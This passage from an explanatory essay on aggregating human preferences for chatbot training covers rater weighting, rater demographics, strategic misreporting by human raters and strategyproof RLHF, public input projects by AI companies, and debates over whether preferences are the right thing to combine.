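Even in a balanced pool, raters who make more comparisons can have more influence. Zhang and colleagues collected preferences from 3,603 people in their five countries. The median rater completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249, so if every comparison counts equally, the busiest had nearly ten times the influence of the median rater. Suppose 50 raters from X make 40 comparisons each and 50 raters from Y make 10 each. If every comparison counts equally, A wins 68% of the vote. Dividing each comparison's weight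 by the number of comparisons its rater made gives every person one vote, and A's share falls to 50%.

Stanford's *Whose Preferences?*, a set of course slides, illustrates the choice of how to weight people with an AI assistant that learns from reviewers at a scientific conference. Counting every review equally favours senior researchers, who review more, and native English speakers, who write faster. Counting every reviewer equally removes that advantage but makes the result noisier, since someone who wrote two reviews counts as much as someone who wrote fifty. The imbalance can also grow, because people who get good help use the assistant more and so supply more of its data. In the slides' simple model, a 10% advantage becomes 40% after 15 rounds. One remedy is to set a minimum number of responses from each group before collecting any.

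### Who the raters are

For years, few preference datasets recorded much about their raters. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) helped to change that by linking chatbot ratings to the backgrounds and stated views of 1,500 people from 75 countries. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many preference judgements still come from very few people, sometimes the developer's own staff. In one pool, 89.1% of the raters identified as male and the median age was 26.

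Raters from many countries can still be a narrow group. The 599 raters for *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI agents handle private information, lived in more than 20 countries. But all of them had a degree, spoke fluent English, and had completed at least 200 earlier tasks on the recruitment site with an approval rate of 99% or more. These filters probably improve the quality of the work, but they exclude most of the world's adults.

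Outsiders often can't check a commercial pool of raters. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) looked at what Google had published about its early Gemini models. Google wrote that it considered gender, age, race and ethnicity for "certain" data projects, but did not make clear whether those projects included preference data. It also did not disclose how many comparisons it had collected or whether it had filtered them.

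Raters also don't always report their own preferences. Zhang and colleagues told theirs to ignore what the company or other people might value, but note that raters elsewhere often follow a rubric. In that case, the person who writes the rubric may have more influence than any rater, and making the raters more diverse changes the result less.

The mix of raters matters more when groups differ more. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) warns that a single overall score can mask disagreement between populations, and recruits a representative sample for that reason. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose the better of two actions in everyday scenarios, and every demographic group favoured actions that showed a given trait about equally often. This is some evidence that the mix matters less, but most of the raters lived in the United States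 or Britain, and two groups with the same average can still disagree about particular cases. For example, one group might favour caution in medical scenarios and the other group in financial ones.

### Strategic answers

A representative pool can still produce a misleading result if people misreport their preferences. In the population where 55% rank A ≻ B ≻ C and 45% rank B ≻ C ≻ A, the majority can make A win under BT by pretending to rank B last. The table gives each option's summed win rates, including when the minority lies too.

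| What raters report | A | B | C | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 1.10 | 1.45 | 0.45 | B |
| The 55% rank B last | 1.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | A |
| The 55% rank B last and the 45% rank C first | 1.10 | 0.45 | 1.45 | C |

The last row shows the risk to the majority. If the 45% expect the lie, they can rank C first, since they prefer C to A. C then wins, although it is nobody's favourite and the 55% like it least.

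The lie also takes a lot of coordination, because A overtakes B only if more than 35% of all raters, or nearly two thirds of the majority, join in. Hired raters have little reason to organise on that scale, but members of the public who care about the outcome have more. In a closer contest, far fewer raters would be enough.

Raters can gain without misreporting which option they prefer. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that, in an idealised form of RLHF with linear rewards, a rater always does better by exaggerating how strongly they prefer it. In the earlier 80/20 population, the votes split 50–50 because the 80% prefer A only mildly and pick it 62% of the time. If they picked it every time, A would win about 80% of comparisons.

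*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters. Rater 1 values only an answer's first feature and rater 2 values only its second. Answer a has half a unit of each, and answer b has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. The total value is 1 for a and 0.75 for b, so a system that maximises average utility picks a. But if rater 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, a's reported total falls to 0.5 and b wins. Rater 1 gains a quarter of a unit and rater 2 loses half. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case a single rater can destroy nearly all the achievable utility by exaggerating about a feature nobody cares about. Raters can also manipulate MaxMin-RLHF, which protects the worst-off group.

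A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, any strategyproof method can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average utility. The proof uses a classic result from voting theory, that a strategyproof method must follow one fixed voter, choose between two fixed options, or pick at random among methods of these kinds. Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite, worth 1 to that rater and 0 to the others, and all ten value a compromise at 0.99. Picking a rater at random and choosing their favourite is strategyproof, but it never selects the compromise and yields an average utility of only 0.1.

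The proposed method gives up a little protection for much better results. It estimates how much weight each rater puts on each feature, takes the median across raters, and chooses the chatbot that does best under pessimistic assumptions about what remains uncertain. One person's exaggeration barely moves a median, just as it barely moves Tournesol's quantile.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons per rater. With k raters, the average utility lost is at most roughly √(d/k) + k√(d/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. To keep the second term from growing as raters are added, the number of comparisons per rater must rise with the square of the number of raters, which is a lot to ask of volunteers. The proofs also assume linear rewards and a chatbot that can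 vary each feature independently. A median ignores strong minority preferences as well as false reports. In the Pell Grant example, most customers put little weight on the grant, so the median weight would be low however much the poorer students needed it.

Paying people for honesty is another possibility. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes older payment schemes that reward truthful opinions even when nobody can check them against a right answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. Payments seem least likely to work on a rater who cares more about the chatbot's politics than about the fee.

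### Attempts at public input

Before chatbots became popular, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad et al., 2018) used data from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. It modelled the preferences of about 1.3 million people and averaged the models to make choices in new situations. The visitors were self-selected, and the site's designers decided which facts about the potential victims visitors saw.

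*WeBuildAI* (2019), by Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, involved far fewer people but gave them more to decide. A food charity in Pittsburgh needed to choose which organisation should receive each donation. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff helped build models of their own views, and the system used Borda's rule to combine the models' rankings. Participants also had a say in how much each group's vote should count, a decision organisers usually make themselves.

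In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project let the public write principles for a chatbot. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes a sample of about 1,000 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and geography, who voted on proposed rules and could add their own. According to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023), the raw results became 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's existing list. The team then trained one model on each list. The organisers still chose which public to ask and how to condense thousands of votes into a text.

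OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) began with concrete answers instead of rules. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each ranked four answers to between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model instructed to apply its Model Spec, the company's written rules for its chatbots. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

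The 80% is hard to interpret as public approval of the rules, because participants never read them. OpenAI picked the prompts, generated the answers, and used a ranking model already trained on human preference data. Staff and AI models then turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred some, and set others aside. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI acknowledges most of these limits.

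Other projects give people time to learn and talk before they answer. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta ran one on chatbots with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States (*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). A later forum on AI agents, in November 2025, had six corporate partners and 503 participants from the United States and India. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that the participants read briefing materials vetted by academics and non-profits, questioned experts, and met in small groups. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, but became more open to these if the agent had to get approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask about cultural norms instead of assuming them.

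The wording of the questions still limits what such a forum can conclude. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists two guiding questions: how people should use AI agents, and where users see the most value in them. Neither question covers whether companies should release agents at all.

Larger samples do not remove the organisers' discretion. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans and found that 64% feared AI would cause job losses and 48% ranked curing diseases among their top three hopes. These figures are precise, but many different chatbot policies would be consistent with them.

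### What "democratic" would require

"Democratic" can mean at least five things: everyone affected has a chance to take part, each person counts equally, people know the rule that combines their views, they can deliberate first, and they can contest the result. A system may do well on one and badly on another. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) similarly holds that AI governance must at least be representative, transparent and accountable.

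The projects above are much more inclusive than a pool of 40 contractors, but all of them leave out people the product affects. Anthropic asked only Americans about a chatbot that also has users in other countries, and OpenAI required participants to read English. A random sample does not need to be large to represent a population well if organisers draw it from the right population and most of those invited take part.

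An aggregation formula can easily give participants unequal weight. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked participants in the OpenAI project to rate criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10, and let them write their own. One of their scoring rules multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that one person wrote and rated at 10 therefore counts as much as one that 16 people rated at 5 on average. Unlike most developers, the researchers present this as one possible rule among many and published the data so that others could try different ones.

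Publishing the aggregation rule lets people check how their answers count, but it also helps them game the rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) observes that raters become strategic once they understand how their answers are aggregated. Keeping the rule secret is a poor solution because someone with the resources to manipulate a ranking can often work out the rule by experiment, while ordinary participants cannot. It is better to publish a rule that is fairly hard to exploit, even if it is not fully strategyproof.

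Ordinary preference data is weakest on deliberation. A rater looks at two answers alone for a few minutes. OpenAI notes that its participants judged each case in isolation, without weighing principles against each other, such as permitting erotica against protecting children. The forums give participants much more time and information, but they involve fewer people and cover fewer questions.

The companies' projects are furthest from meeting the requirement that people can contest the result. Participants only advise the companies, which make the decisions. OpenAI is least likely to adopt public proposals that concern the highest-ranking rules in its Model Spec. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which now guides its chatbot's training, describes the company's own intentions. More than a dozen outsiders reviewed it, including a judge and a Vatican official, according to Harvard Gazette's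 *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). One of them, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, points out that it is not a constitution in the legal sense of "flowing from the governed", and says Anthropic has been open about this. Its main author, Amanda Askell, says in W Magazine's *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* that the company is surely missing some perspectives now, and that she hopes to widen the consultation to include the major religious and political traditions.

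A company has decent reasons to keep the final decision for itself. OpenAI's reviewers considered risks that no participant could see in a single conversation, such as whether a permissive rule would allow political manipulation on a huge scale. A company is also legally responsible for its product. But if the organiser picks the questions, interprets the answers and can reject the outcome, the process is a consultation, and calling it democratic is an overstatement.

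Some proposals would transfer real power to citizens. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who, after a three-month briefing, would serve for two years and choose three constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, research organisations and petitions with 100,000 signatures. Companies could decline all three but would then lose access to federal contracts. The proposal does well on deliberation and equal weight, but a government agency would have a lot of influence over the choice because it would help to compile the training materials and would assess the candidate constitutions. People outside the United States would have no vote. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies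 and national governments. No assembly of either kind yet governs a major chatbot.

### Are preferences the right thing to combine?

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) make the case for social choice theory in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. Developers already have to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers, and researchers have studied such decisions for centuries. Halpern and colleagues add that the theory lets developers state precisely which properties they want, so that others can see and dispute the assumptions. In the 55–45 population, for example, a developer who didn't know the Borda theorem might mistake B's first place for a measurement of quality.

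But the theory needs preferences as input, and raters may not have any. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of research showing that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the question. In two RLHF datasets, they found that inconsistent answers leaned systematically in one direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. They conclude that developers should check whether answers are preferences before deciding how to combine them. They are right, but the size of these changes also shows how much whoever sets the threshold for that check can affect the results. The threshold may exclude raters who are inconsistent because they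 are torn between two values, not because they are indifferent.

Even a consistent choice may be a bad guide to what someone wants. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, describes a hypothetical smart pantry that keeps offering a person Doritos because the person always eats them, despite preferring something healthier. People also adapt their wishes to what they know or think possible. A student who has never heard of the Pell Grant won't ask a chatbot about it, and may prefer an answer that leaves it out.

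Another problem is that people have preferences about what others may read. The same chapter retells a 1970 example by the economist Amartya Sen. Prude would most like nobody to read a controversial book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each decides for himself whether to read it, Prude declines and Lewd reads it, although both would prefer that Prude read it instead. Respecting each person's freedom conflicts with a unanimous preference, and unanimity is supposed to be the least controversial requirement in social choice. The scores from a vote on a chatbot's answers do not separate voters' preferences about their own conversations from their preferences about everyone else's.

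In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2025) go further, arguing that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values and that some values can't be traded off on a single scale. In their view, the people concerned should negotiate and agree on standards suited to an AI system's role, such as those of a good assistant, and the system should follow them. Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue in *A Matter of Principle?* that people affected by an AI system have claims to fair treatment, and that the system should follow principles that come from a fair process and can be justified to people with different beliefs. The force of a claim, unlike that of a preference, depends on the reason behind it, so the poorer students' claim to hear about financial aid doesn't get weaker because 80% of customers find the subject dull.

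These objections are strong against treating a set of quick comparisons as the will of the people, but weaker against social choice in general, because people will also disagree about roles, principles and claims, and someone has to settle those disagreements. Halpern and colleagues note that a written constitution also comes from combining people's preferences over principles, and that someone must still use discretion when the principles conflict.

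One prompt in Hitzig and colleagues' data was about the economic advantages of polygyny, the marriage of one man to several women, in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the chatbot to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it. Others wanted it to include relevant Islamic context or discuss harms to women. Asking for reasons made the conflict easier to understand, but the researchers' shorter list, which keeps up to four highly rated and compatible criteria per prompt, still had to favour one side. It includes mentioning gender equality but omits the Islamic context. The researchers acknowledge that such lists often reflect the dominant views among their participants.

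People's reasons also only partly predict their choices. When 982 people ranked new answers, the answer that scored higher on the participants' criteria won a little over 60% of comparisons, against 50% for a random guess. Some of the remaining error comes from disagreement between raters, which no single score could remove.

A more practical reply is to use preferences where they are good evidence and limit them where they are not. Answer length is a matter of taste, so the chatbot can follow each user's choice. People setting a shared rule about medical advice need to be informed and have time to deliberate. Protection from serious harm should not depend on a majority, so a developer can rule out some answers before anyone votes. Deciding which questions belong in which category is also a political choice, and so far the public has had the least say in it.
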